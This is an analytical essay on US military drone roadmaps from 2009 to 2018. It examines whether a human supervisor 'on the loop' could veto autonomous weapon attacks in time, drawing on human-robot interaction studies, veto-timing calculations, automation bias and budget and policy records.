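The planners could answer that automatic engagement might be for missile defence, where nobody has time to approve each shot. That is plausible, since they wanted later drones to defend against missiles. But then the reason for automating the shot was speed, not a lack of pilots. They could also argue that approvals become a burden once one pilot controls many aircraft. If ten drones each found a target in the same minute, she would have an average of six seconds for each decision. The shortage of pilots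 would then be a reason to automate the decision to fire, but only because the planners had already given her so many aircraft.

The planners' reading therefore fits the automation they expected first well, but fits the final phase of the Flight Plan less well. Even a sympathetic officer, Daniel Leaf, seems to have wanted a further safeguard. Isherwood quoted Leaf, a retired general who had once developed requirements for the Air Staff, as saying that a mix of manned and unmanned aircraft "ensures we will have a human stake in the lethal business of war". Leaf may have meant that some pilots should still risk their lives, or that people should keep making the decisions. In either case, he was relying on crewed aircraft rather than a supervisor at a ground station to provide the human stake.

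## Could a supervisor stop an attack in time?

The planners' reading depends on a working override. If the person monitoring a drone can stop it before it fires at the wrong truck, she still controls the attack. The critics answer that nobody can supervise a decision that takes microseconds. Both sides can quote page 41 of the Flight Plan, where the U.S. Air Force predicted that decisions would take microseconds and, two paragraphs later, promised that people could override the system "instantaneously".

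The two statements are compatible if the software decides in microseconds and then waits before firing. But a drone that waits twenty seconds before every shot loses most of the speed that the planners wanted from the perceive-act line. Alternatively, "instantaneously" could describe only the machine, which would carry out a command as soon as it arrived. The supervisor could then take as long as she needed, but some attacks would go ahead in the meantime. For example, the drone might destroy a farmer's truck before she stopped it from attacking another.

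### How many drones one person can supervise

Engineers of the period had studied a related question, which was how many vehicles one person could handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this number the fan-out. It depends on how long a robot can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable (the neglect time) and how long a person needs to put it right (the interaction time):

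vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for nine minutes before it needs an operator's help, and helping it takes three minutes. After helping one drone, the operator has time to help three others before the first needs her again, so she can run four.

Olsen and Goodrich warned that the equation was incomplete, because interaction time grows with the number of robots. The operator has to choose which robot to help, then work out what it is doing and what has gone wrong. They thought the second task probably limited fan-out most, however capable the robots were.

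Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a vehicle spends waiting for help. It may wait because the operator is busy with another vehicle, or because she has not noticed that it needs her. Their version is:

vehicles per operator = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits three minutes for the operator, the result is 9 / 6 + 1, or 2.5. In practice that means two drones, half the original number. Cummings and Mitchell intended even this as an upper limit, not a prediction of what a particular person could manage.

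In the first calculation, the operator also has no spare time, because each of the four drones takes three of every twelve minutes. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, even three drones would be too many, since they would keep her busy 75% of the time.

### An experiment with a thirty-second veto

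Cummings and Mitchell tested their version on twelve people, nine of them officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves, but the operators had to change routes and schedules when something unexpected happened.

Three people used each of the four versions of the software. The first showed the schedule as a table and the second as a timeline. The third also suggested ways to spread out busy periods. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself once a drone had met the rules of engagement, unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with thirteen.

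Cummings and Mitchell described the people using the fourth version as "on-the-loop". Their paper appeared in March 2008, fourteen months before the Flight Plan, so the Flight Plan was not the first text to use the phrase. There is no sign that the Air Force took it from them. But at least some engineers were already using it for a person with a short time to veto a weapon, so a reader who took the Air Force to mean the same thing had a precedent for that reading.

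In the experiment, 63% of waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one occurred because operators had not noticed that a drone needed them. Some operators forgot to fire and left a drone circling, and others let one fly into a dangerous area. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting in the formula, the predicted number of drones per operator in the harder session fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software.

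Operators with the veto had the smallest fall, 36%. Those whose software suggested schedule changes did worst, because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. These results give the planners some support, since automating the firing left people better able to manage the rest of the mission. But only three people tested each version, so the differences could easily change in a larger trial.

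Cummings and Mitchell's experiment measured how long drones waited for attention. It did not test the override, and they did not report whether anyone needed to veto a mistaken shot or did so in time. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so the 30 seconds does not indicate how long a real operator would need.

### Why a manageable workload is not enough

A security guard who looks at a bank of cameras one at a time has an easy job, but Olsen and Goodrich point out that he is likely to miss a fast intrusion because he will probably be looking at another camera when it happens. Similarly, a supervisor whose drones rarely need attention can have a light workload on average, but an attack she should stop can still be over before she looks.

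A drone that selects and attacks targets without ever asking for help has a very long neglect time, so the fan-out formula allows one person to supervise many of them. Unless engineers count mistaken attacks as poor performance, a drone that often hits the wrong truck will score as well as one that never does. Crandall (2009) called neglect time and interaction time valuable measures but "not rich enough". For a veto, the most important quantity is the time available, which neither measure includes.

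Scholtz, in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, came closer to what a veto requires. She studied semi-autonomous driving vehicles and took into account both the time a person needed to understand the situation and the time the intervention took. A supervisor vetoing an attack would have to do both before it was too late to stop the weapon.

Suppose an armed drone shows its operator a truck and starts a 20-second countdown to firing. She needs 5 seconds to notice the alert, 15 to judge whether the truck is a proper target and 3 to cancel, and the satellite link adds 2 seconds in all. Her command arrives after 25 seconds, 5 seconds after the missile has launched, even though she was paying attention, made the right decision and had only one drone to watch.

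Now give her the four drones from the first calculation, where she is always in the middle of a three-minute task. If she finishes that task before she turns to the alert, the results look like this:

| Time from machine decision to launch | Operator is free | Operator finishes her current task first |
|---|---|---|
| A few microseconds | Too late | Too late |
| 20 seconds | Too late by 5 seconds | Too late |
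| 60 seconds | In time, with 35 seconds to spare | In time only if the task has 35 seconds or less to run |
| 5 minutes | In time | In time, since she needs at most 3 minutes 25 seconds |

In the third row, if the alert is equally likely to come at any point in the three-minute task, the supervisor stops the attack about 19% of the time (35 seconds out of 180). She could stop more attacks by dropping the task as soon as an alert appears, but then another drone goes without help, and she still could not handle two alerts at once. The fan-out is four in every row.

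The critics are right that a supervisor could not stop a weapon that fires as soon as it selects a target. The planners could be right about a weapon that delays firing long enough for her to intervene. She may also gain a few seconds after launch if she is still in contact with the missile and can steer it away from its target.

### Time to judge, and reasons to agree

The 15 seconds for judgement are the most doubtful figure in that example, because people who supervise a usually reliable machine tend to stop checking it. Engineers call this automation bias. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* describes a test by Dunlap in which people controlled four to eight simulated combat drones. The software's proposals were usually correct, so the operators got used to accepting them, and the drones attacked more things that were not targets. These operators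 had to approve each proposal, so the problem is not limited to systems that act unless a supervisor vetoes them.

The Patriot crews in Iraq, who had about fifteen seconds to veto an attack, are the closest thing to a combat test. The system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people, and the operators did not use the veto. Cummings and colleagues blame the short deadline, but also confusing and often wrong displays and a lack of training on a very complicated system. More time might not have helped, because the crews would still have been looking at the same wrong information. The case is strong evidence that a veto alone does not give a person control, though it is weaker evidence about a slow drone with a good camera over an empty road.

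Cummings and colleagues also compared how many vehicles people had managed in earlier simulations. Operators could handle four or five when the software needed their approval and they had some help with navigation. They managed eight to twelve with more automation, including software that acted unless the operator vetoed it. In the study with the highest number, twelve Tomahawk missiles, the operator still approved decisions about the mission, but all the flying and navigation were automated. Tomahawks are an easy case because they fly one way and need little attention. Even so, the result suggests that planners could use fewer pilots by having one person supervise many vehicles, without letting the vehicles choose their own targets.

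More recent work has gone well beyond twelve. Mobility Engineering Technology's undated article *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* reports a study of one person in charge of 100 ground and air robots. An algorithm rated the supervisor's workload as normal in 95% of its estimates, and the longest continuous overload in one part of the mission lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. This supports the planners' hope that a few people could direct a swarm, but it applies only partly to weapons, because the algorithm estimated how busy the supervisor was, not whether she could catch a mistake. An overload of three and a half minutes may not matter if the robots are searching a building, but it would outlast every veto period in the table except the longest.

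### What an effective override would have required

For "on the loop" to mean effective control, the planners would first have had to set a minimum time between the alert appearing on the supervisor's screen and the last moment her command could still stop the weapon. A minimum based on the average operator would be too short about half the time, so they would have had to allow for slower operators and for a supervisor who was busy with another drone when the alert arrived. That would also have meant limiting how many drones could require a decision at once.

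The supervisor would need to see the imagery as well as the software's label for the target. The alerts would also have to be selective. Olsen and Goodrich mention a camera system that alerts a guard whenever it detects movement, so in a storm it shows him only trees moving in the wind. A drone operator who gets an alert for every parked truck will soon cancel too many attacks or ignore all the alerts.

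The drone would also need a rule for when it receives no reply from the supervisor. Its software could start the countdown only after her workstation had confirmed that the alert was on the screen, and hold fire if the link failed before the countdown ended. Without that rule, the drone would go ahead with the attack if its signal were jammed. The 2011 Roadmap accepts significant delays at its highest level of autonomy, which would be incompatible with this kind of control over an individual strike unless the drone waited out the delay.

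Someone would have to test whether a supervisor could stop an attack in time. Testers could insert mistaken targets into a long, otherwise uneventful simulated mission and count how many of the resulting attacks operators stopped before launch. Planners would have to decide in advance what number was good enough. If operators stopped 60 of 100 mistaken attacks, they would have some control over the weapon, but their supervision would have failed to prevent the other 40.

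For some weapons, no such test could succeed. Buckley and colleagues, who concluded that defence against high-speed missiles required autonomous aircraft, assumed in one estimate that each aircraft could detect a missile 20 kilometres away. A missile travelling at a kilometre per second, about three times the speed of sound, covers that distance in 20 seconds. The operator who needs 25 seconds would be too late, and the defending weapon also needs time to reach its target. People can still decide when to switch such a defence on, where to point it and when to switch it off. This is real control, but they exercise it before the attack begins, and a planner who relied on it would have had to say so instead of promising an override.

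## Did the roadmaps commit the military to anything?

Whether a supervisor could stop an attack matters only if someone builds the weapon and assigns a person to supervise it. Critics took the passages in the 2009 and 2011 roadmaps as evidence that the military meant to build it. They could also be forecasts of what computers would be able to do, or arguments for money to develop them.

Forecasts in the roadmaps are hard to separate from arguments for funding, because one sentence can be both. The Air Force phrased its prediction about AI and combat decisions as a forecast, but the prediction appeared in a plan full of projects that needed funding, along with a warning that opponents wanted to automate their own drones. A budget officer who believed the prediction would have had a reason to spend. The US Air Force's *RPA Vector*, which replaced the Flight Plan in 2014, argued for funding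 openly. Its vision "advocates for continued investment in autonomy", which the Air Force considered necessary to keep the force affordable.

### How the planners described their own documents

The Air Force called the Flight Plan actionable, but that description fits only its list of immediate tasks, many of which depended on funding. At most, the Air Force committed to seeking money for those tasks, which had little to do with who decides to fire.

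In 2011 the Pentagon said that its fictional scenarios were not requirements. That disclaimer covers the scenario in which an MQ-1000 shoots down an enemy drone, but not the vision of gradually reducing human control, which the planners also called a goal. Calling it a goal went further than forecasting it, but they never said how far the reduction should go, so nobody could have checked whether a service had met the goal.

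The next edition, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014), gives the fullest account of what such a roadmap is for. The department wrote that the roadmap "can shape" the services' investments, and listed budget planners, laboratories, industry and congressional staff among its readers. The charter of the department's task force on unmanned aircraft required a roadmap, and the department described publication as biennial. Because new editions were due on a schedule, the publication of one is poor evidence of a new decision.

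A roadmap can still influence what companies develop. A company that reads about robotic wingmen may spend its own money on one years before the military asks for it, and the department said it hoped to influence industry's research in this way. Critics could fairly argue that the roadmaps made autonomous weapons more likely, even though they didn't order any.

### From a roadmap to a weapon

A paragraph in a roadmap would not get a regional commander a drone that hunts for missile launchers and attacks them by itself. According to the Department of Defense, regional commanders submit a list each year of things their forces need to do but cannot. A commander might report that her forces cannot destroy missile launchers before they move. The Joint Staff then recommends solutions, and a council chaired by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decides which gaps are most important to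 fill.

The council also approves requirements, which set out what the forces must be able to do and how well. The commander's requirement might be to destroy a launcher within ten minutes after it appears, and a crewed bomber could be the best way to meet it. The department stressed that "there are no requirements for unmanned systems within the Joint force" and that such systems got no special consideration.

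At this stage the weapon is still unfunded. One of the services has to add the weapon to its spending plans, where it competes with every other approved requirement, and the department can revise those plans before they go into the president's budget. The commander has a funded programme only if Congress then provides the money.

A weapons policy, by contrast, sets conditions that a programme must meet. The department's November 2012 directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires a policy review before formal development begins on any weapon that would use autonomy in a novel way.

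The drone over the valley would very probably need that review. The 2009 and 2011 roadmaps did not impose such a review, approve a requirement, or provide any money.

However, during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the military bought many unmanned systems to meet urgent needs and fielded them immediately, without the usual review of requirements. It could therefore have been acquiring an autonomous weapon in 2009 even if it had no formal requirement for one.

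### Where the money went

In the 2014 budget, the Department of Defense planned to spend $23.9 billion on unmanned systems over five years, including $21.7 billion on aircraft. The five-year plan in the 2011 budget had included about $31 billion for aircraft, although the two figures may not count exactly the same things. Funding for developing and buying drones had fallen by a third in a single year. The final phases of the Flight Plan would have needed sustained investment, but the department was cutting back before the third of the plan's four phases had begun.

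The totals don't show whether anyone was paying for autonomous attacks. The Department of Defense's table divides the money by air, ground and sea, and then into research, procurement and operations. The table in the department's next roadmap, for 2017 to 2042, divides a request of $4.2 billion among the services and agencies. Neither table lists autonomy separately. Work on target selection could be in almost any of the research figures, or in a classified programme that the tables leave out.

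Descriptions of individual projects are more useful. The project closest to what critics feared is the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small expendable weapon that could loiter over a wide area. The Department of Defense wrote in its 2014 roadmap that these weapons could operate in swarms and "autonomously search for and destroy critical mobile targets". It listed them among systems the Air Force was considering, which is well short of buying them.

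Recent improvements to the concept had added what the department called "man-in-the-loop functionality", which let a human controller choose a new target or abort an attack. The label was wrong for the abort function, because a person who can only abort is on the loop. But the developers had started with a weapon that could attack by itself and then given a human some control over it, the opposite of the progression that critics described.

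The Army had also planned a loitering missile that would search an area and pursue targets, but dropped it as too costly and complex. It kept a missile that relied on other units to find its targets.

The Air Force spent some money on research into supervision as well as autonomy. In its Foxhunt project, small drones launched from a larger aircraft would cooperate to seek out targets, anticipate their movements and hand tasks to one another. The Air Force reported some progress but discontinued the project in 2013 "to pursue other objectives". Another project, FLEX-IT, developed ways for crews to switch automated behaviours on and off and move smoothly between levels of automation. This is close to the control over a drone's autonomy that the Flight Plan had promised supervisors, but FLEX-IT was only a research project.

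The strongest evidence against a commitment is in the 2014 roadmap, where the Department of Defense wrote that its leaders and the Navy's considered autonomy a high priority, but that "specific pathways" for introducing more of it "have not been identified". The Air Force had published a "Path to Autonomy", with dates, almost five years earlier. The department would probably not have written this if it had adopted the Air Force's path as an instruction.

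### How the wording changed after 2011

The first change of emphasis came in July 2012, when the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, published the task-force report on extending human capability that Michael Schmitt later quoted.

In the 2014 roadmap's new vision statement, the Department of Defense wanted unmanned systems that were affordable, flexible and interoperable, and it no longer mentioned reducing human control. Galdorisi attributed the 2011 sentence to this edition, but it is not in the vision statement, where earlier planners had put it. Something similar appears in the technology chapter, where the department wrote that research was moving toward systems "able to make decisions and react without human interaction". This describes a trend in research rather than the department's vision for the whole unmanned force.

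The planners also rewrote the paragraph about lethal force that had appeared twice in 2011. They kept the statements that humans decided both whether to use force and which target to attack, and that supervised defensive weapons had existed for decades. But the version on page 24 omits the assurance that humans would keep control of these decisions "for the foreseeable future". In its place, the department promised to "carefully consider the implications of autonomy in weapon systems" and cited the directive's policy review.

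The 2012 directive strengthened the practical safeguard. Nothing enforced the 2011 promise, but the directive gave officials a way to stop a weapon before development. A critic could still call the change a retreat, because the department replaced a promise about the outcome with a promise to follow a procedure, which made its long-term intentions less clear.

Elsewhere in the 2014 edition, the department extended the supervisor's role to weapons, writing that operators and intelligence staff must receive enough information to "monitor, and override if necessary" the autonomous controls of a drone's sensors or weapons. This is on-the-loop control of a weapon, although the passage doesn't use the term. The passage is more explicit than the Flight Plan, which never said that the "certain decisions" a human would monitor included firing.

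The new fictional scenario is tamer than the one with the MQ-1000. In 2020, a country called Norachi tries to sell nuclear material, and crewed aircraft attack the convoy carrying it. A joint strike fighter acts as the command ship for drones that relay messages, jam radars and support the strike, but no drone attacks anything on its own authority.

The department also told developers to "take the 'man' out of unmanned". In the next sentence, it explained that personnel were the Pentagon's greatest single cost and that the drones needed too many people to operate and maintain them. This supports the planners' reading, at least for 2014, although the phrase, quoted alone, could easily be mistaken for a statement about killing rather than saving labour.

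### What the Air Force kept

The US Air Force called the *RPA Vector* a "visionary document" that "can inform" the process of setting requirements, a more modest description than the "actionable plan" of the 2009 Flight Plan. The Air Force also said it had balanced the effects envisioned in the Flight Plan with "the reality of constrained resources". It warned that the capabilities in the *RPA Vector* reflected a mixture of funded programmes, research and proposed concepts, so a drone's inclusion does not show that it was funded.

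It kept the argument about speed, with a new example. Some modern fighters are so unstable that a pilot cannot react quickly enough to keep them flying, so a computer shares the flying and makes the corrections. The example explains why people accept automation at speeds they cannot match. But it is a poor guide to targeting, because the pilot has already chosen the manoeuvre and the computer only keeps the aircraft stable, whereas a computer that chose which aircraft to shoot down would be making a different kind of decision.

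In 2009 the Air Force expected the OODA loop to become so short that perception led almost directly to action. In 2014 it still expected autonomy to speed up the loop within 25 years, but the purpose was now to give critical information "to decision makers" far faster than humans could. That wording leaves somebody to make the decision after the machine has supplied the information.

The Air Force still wrote that machines able to select and attack targets independently were a future possibility "from a technology perspective". "To achieve this", it and the Pentagon would first have to address the legal, moral and ethical concerns and consider minimum safeguards. The condition is much the same as in the Flight Plan and has the same weakness, because "to achieve this" treats the concerns as a step on the way to the weapon. That the Air Force was still setting this condition also shows that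 nobody had settled the question in the five years since it called for a debate "in the near term".

The new plan was much stricter about having one crew control several drones to save labour. In the near term this would require "no lethal effects and a permissive environment", meaning airspace without serious opposition. The targets could not move, and the task could not involve watching people or their activities. Colonel Mathewson's 2009 slides had assumed that crews would share patrols by 2012, but Reaper patrols often consisted of following people.

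### The roadmap for 2017 to 2042

The Department of Defense completed this edition in 2018, six years after the directive. In it, the department envisions unmanned systems working with crewed ones to "compress the warfighters' decision-making process" and reduce the risk to human life. The department was still interested in speed but assigned the decisions to the warfighters.

"On the loop" appears here too, in a chapter on screens and controls. The department wanted these to support a human who is in the loop, on it or "off the loop", meaning without control over an autonomous system. It cited the *RPA Vector* and a 2015 Air Force study for this range of options. The Flight Plan had treated the move from "in" to "on" as a trend over decades, but the designers in 2018 treated all three positions as options that an operator might need, perhaps during a single mission.

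The same chapter quotes Ray Mabus, a former secretary of the Navy, who said there was no plan to take the human out of the loop but that it was "time to redefine where the human fits". He probably meant to reassure people, but moving the human from approving attacks to watching them would also be consistent with his remark.

The department was more direct about weapons than before. It called the use of lethal force the "most contentious" task that autonomous machines might perform. It expected armed wingmen to take over most of the identifying, tracking and ranking of targets, leaving the operator free to concentrate on the threat and "the decision to engage". The operator would then still be in the loop for firing, but at best on the loop for identifying the target.

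The department also clearly wanted to keep the option open. It warned that an international ban would "severely limit" its ability to develop and use lethal autonomous weapons. It disclosed that the Pentagon's planning guidance for 2018 to 2022 included "direction on autonomous weapons development". The Pentagon uses planning guidance to tell the services what to prepare for, so this is better evidence of an official instruction than anything in the 2009 and 2011 roadmaps. The department did not reveal the direction itself, which could have included limits as well as orders to proceed.

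### The forecast and the calendar

The last phase of the Flight Plan, with automatic target engagement and swarming, began in October 2024. Three of the plan's ideas can be followed through its successors:

| Idea | Flight Plan, 2009 | US Air Force, 2014 | Department of Defense, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crew controls several drones | Basic missions in FY2009–10 | Near term, without lethal effects | Near-term goal |
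| Drones work as a swarm | Near-term concept with one operator; fuller swarming in FY2025–47 | Near-term concept with one operator | Mixed swarms that support soldiers, in the far term |
| Drones attack by themselves | Automatic target engagement in FY2025–47 | Technically possible in the future, no date | More highly autonomous systems that could be armed, in the mid- to far term |

The Air Force scheduled control of several drones by one crew for the following year. Nine years later, it was still a near-term goal. This idea had the best economic case and the fewest ethical problems. If the planners could not deliver it on time, their dates for autonomous combat may show ambition but deserve little trust as a schedule.

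In 2018 the Department of Defense stated that it had no autonomous weapon that could search for, identify, track, select and engage targets "independent of a human operator's input". The claim needs a narrow reading, because the Phalanx gun on Navy ships can do much of this against incoming missiles in its autonomous mode. The department was presumably thinking of drones, since it added that these tasks relied heavily on remote operation. Even so, the statement is good evidence that humans were still in the loop, rather than on it, when American drones attacked targets in 2018.

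The statement is too old to describe the weapons of 2026, but the policy has changed less. The department expected to finish a fuller revision of its directive in late 2017, mainly to clarify definitions and procedures. It reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept the requirement for appropriate human judgment. A supervisor with a veto exercises some judgment, so that wording does not by itself require a human in the loop.

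The 2009 forecast has not failed either. Its last phase runs to 2047, and the Air Force did not promise automatic target engagement in the first year or two of that phase.

### Why later events say little about 2009

If the United States fielded a drone that chose and attacked its own targets, that would not prove that the plan of 2009 had worked, though critics might say it did. The people who approved the drone would have had reasons that the planners of 2009 did not. By 2014 the Department of Defense was preparing for opponents in Asia who could contest the air and jam communications, after a decade of flying mostly over countries that could do neither. By 2018 it was counting on machine learning, which had improved greatly since the Flight Plan criticized software that compared targets with templates. Either change could lead to an autonomous weapon even if the planners of 2009 had not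 wanted one.

The absence of such a weapon would not show that the military never intended to build one, either. Budgets fell, some of the technology was late, and the Army gave up its loitering missile because of cost and complexity, not ethical objections.

Records from the time would be much better evidence than any weapon fielded in the 2020s. A requirement approved in 2009 for a drone that attacks without human approval, or a contract to develop one, would support the critics. An order from the same year requiring human approval for every attack would support the planners.
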